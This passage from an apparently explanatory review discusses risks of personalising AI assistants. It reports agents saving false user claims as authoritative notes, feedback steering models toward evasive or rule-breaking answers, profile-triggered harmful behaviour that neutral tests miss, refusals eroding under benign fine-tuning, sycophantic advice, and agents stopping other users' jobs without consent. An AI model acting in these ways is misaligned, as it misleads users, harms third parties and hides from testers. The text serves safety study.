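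Agents that write their own notes can make a claim sound more certain than the user did. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who insists that nobody should ever throw belongings away and calls this method "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves it as a preference. In a new chat, someone asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent tells the client to catalogue everything under Sentimental Archiving. In 38.8% of all runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it.

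Across sixteen models, agents relied on the user's claim in later answers in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it and 35.6% of runs where they had not. This gap may partly exist because agents are more likely to save claims they already accept. But when the researchers firmly instructed one model not to save such claims, its failure rate fell to the level of runs without a saved note, which suggests that the notes themselves contribute to the failures. Editing the note also worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, though it only reduced failures from about 37% to 31%.

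Newer models fail much less often. With one of the two agent programs tested, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But saving a claim still more than doubled the newer models' failure rates. A note saying "the patient believes a double dose is safe" would at least preserve the difference between what the patient thinks and what is true.

### Can a user steer the model towards unsafe behaviour?

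Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method, which learns from the user's next message, does not distinguish benign from adversarial feedback. If a user keeps rewarding evasive or rule-breaking answers, the updates can make the model more likely to give them. The researchers suggest, as an untested possibility, adding principles to the prompt that presents the user's message, so that the model interprets the feedback in light of them.

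Keeping the updates in a personal adapter protects other users, but it also makes harmful changes harder to find. Williams and colleagues point out that users could, deliberately or by accident, train a model to behave harmfully only when given their profile. A test with a neutral profile would miss this, so testers need to run the model with the person's adapter and memory switched on.

Adapting a model to a user can make it less safe even if the user means no harm. After pretraining, developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and the earlier experiments on forgetting found that fine-tuning often weakens skills learned at that stage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety. Someone who uses an assistant ten times a day would supply 100 examples in ten days.

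*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar effect with adapters. Ordinary LoRA training on school maths problems made versions of Gemma and Llama substantially less safe, although training on harmful examples did more damage. Screening the training data for dangerous content wouldn't prevent this, because maths problems contain none. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one earlier study found that training data containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm. If this also holds for personal data, training a model to suit someone who likes bullet points could make it slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests.

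Two kinds of safeguard look promising. *RefusalGuard* limits how far training disturbs the internal structure that refusals depend on. It preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA, and the models remained competitive at maths. *DataShield* (2026) filters the data before training. It measures how far each example would push the model along an internal direction associated with compliance, and removes the examples most likely to degrade safety. With one person's data, such a filter might also remove some of the few examples that show what the person wants.

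These experiments used maths problems and general instructions as training data, so the results may not carry over to small updates from one person's conversations. On-policy methods such as self-distillation usually change a model less than imitation does, so they may also preserve the model's refusals. But a model could keep its scores on the benchmarks in Kleine Buening and colleagues' main experiment while becoming less likely to refuse. A developer can check for this by sending the same dangerous requests to the model with the adapter on and off.

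### Effects on people over time

Sycophancy tests score a model's answers, but they don't show how continued use affects people. In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had no personal information about people in one group. For the second group, it had summaries of each person's earlier conversations, and for the third, a description of each person based on a long survey that everyone had completed beforehand.

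Many of the changes had little to do with personalisation. In all three groups, feelings of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the last. Ratings of its competence and usefulness rose at almost the same rate. Average closeness was 0.06 points higher in the survey group than in the group without personalisation, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.3. Personalisation is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on closeness, at least over five days.

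All the participants used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same questions every day. The 992 include only people who completed all five sessions. About 10% of those who started dropped out, at similar rates in each group.

The two kinds of personalisation did differ in some ways:

- **Sharing information.** People revealed more about themselves each day in every group, but the number of disclosures rose fastest with memory. These people didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did, so they may not have noticed how much they were sharing.
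- **Taking advice.** After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. The survey group then caught up over the following days.
- **Asking other people.** After five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The survey group showed no such drop for friends and experts.

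The researchers suggest that advice from a chatbot that already seems to know the user may feel intrusive at first. This can't explain the memory group's reaction, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. That chatbot had the same instructions to personalise as the survey group's, and the researchers acknowledge that these may have caused the difference. As in Jain and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to personalise may have had more effect than the information about the user.

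In a final task, personalisation didn't make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions from the AI. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons.

Both kinds of personalisation changed the chatbot's input rather than its weights, and the researchers note that fine-tuning could have different effects. Kirk and colleagues changed the weights, but each participant spent only about 52 minutes in their experiment. Neither study followed people for weeks while a model's weights changed to suit them.

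People may also object to the method even if they like the result. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated the acceptability of personalisation at 74 out of 100 when it used explicit judgments and stated preferences, and at 53 when it used passively collected information, such as chat history. Learning from ordinary replies is personalisation of the second kind.

### People outside the pair

When an assistant takes its user's side in a quarrel, it may harm somebody else. In the conflicts Jain and colleagues used, the users had treated another person badly, and a sycophantic answer gives them no reason to apologise. *Tailored to you* cites a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to act considerately in such conflicts. A shared memory can also leak facts about one user to another, as described earlier.

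Other problems appear when several people's assistants compete for the same resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator (one agent that served everyone) with a team of agents that each served one person and could message each other. The table shows average results for two models in three of the four settings.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | Claude Opus 5: coordinator, team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator, team |
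|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for AI jobs | Value of finished work, relative to the best possible | 64%, 30% | 32%, 12% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of merged changes, relative to the best possible | 92%, 81% | 93%, 78% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 71% | 74%, 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips in which one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the team did.

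Much of the evidence points to failures more ordinary than agents fighting for their own users, and no condition in the experiment varied how loyal the agents were. As teams sharing the AI budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the special request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent checked out before the message had entered its input.

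Fixing these failures improved results even though each person kept their own agent. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages let 73% of Opus 5's failed group orders succeed on a rerun, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without this change. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Separate agents can therefore serve a group well, at least when someone has worked out the right procedure.

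The agents sometimes acted against each other's users. With the shared AI budget, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the interference doesn't explain why the teams did worse overall.

The agents in *Worse Together* each received a person's request but had not adapted to that person, so the study is about dividing work between agents, not personalisation. Adaptation could add another problem. An assistant that learns from one patient's approval gets feedback from that patient when it secures an urgent appointment, but none from the patient who lost the slot. A developer who wants the assistant to consider both patients needs another source of information, such as the clinic's records of who was displaced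 and whether anyone rebooked them.
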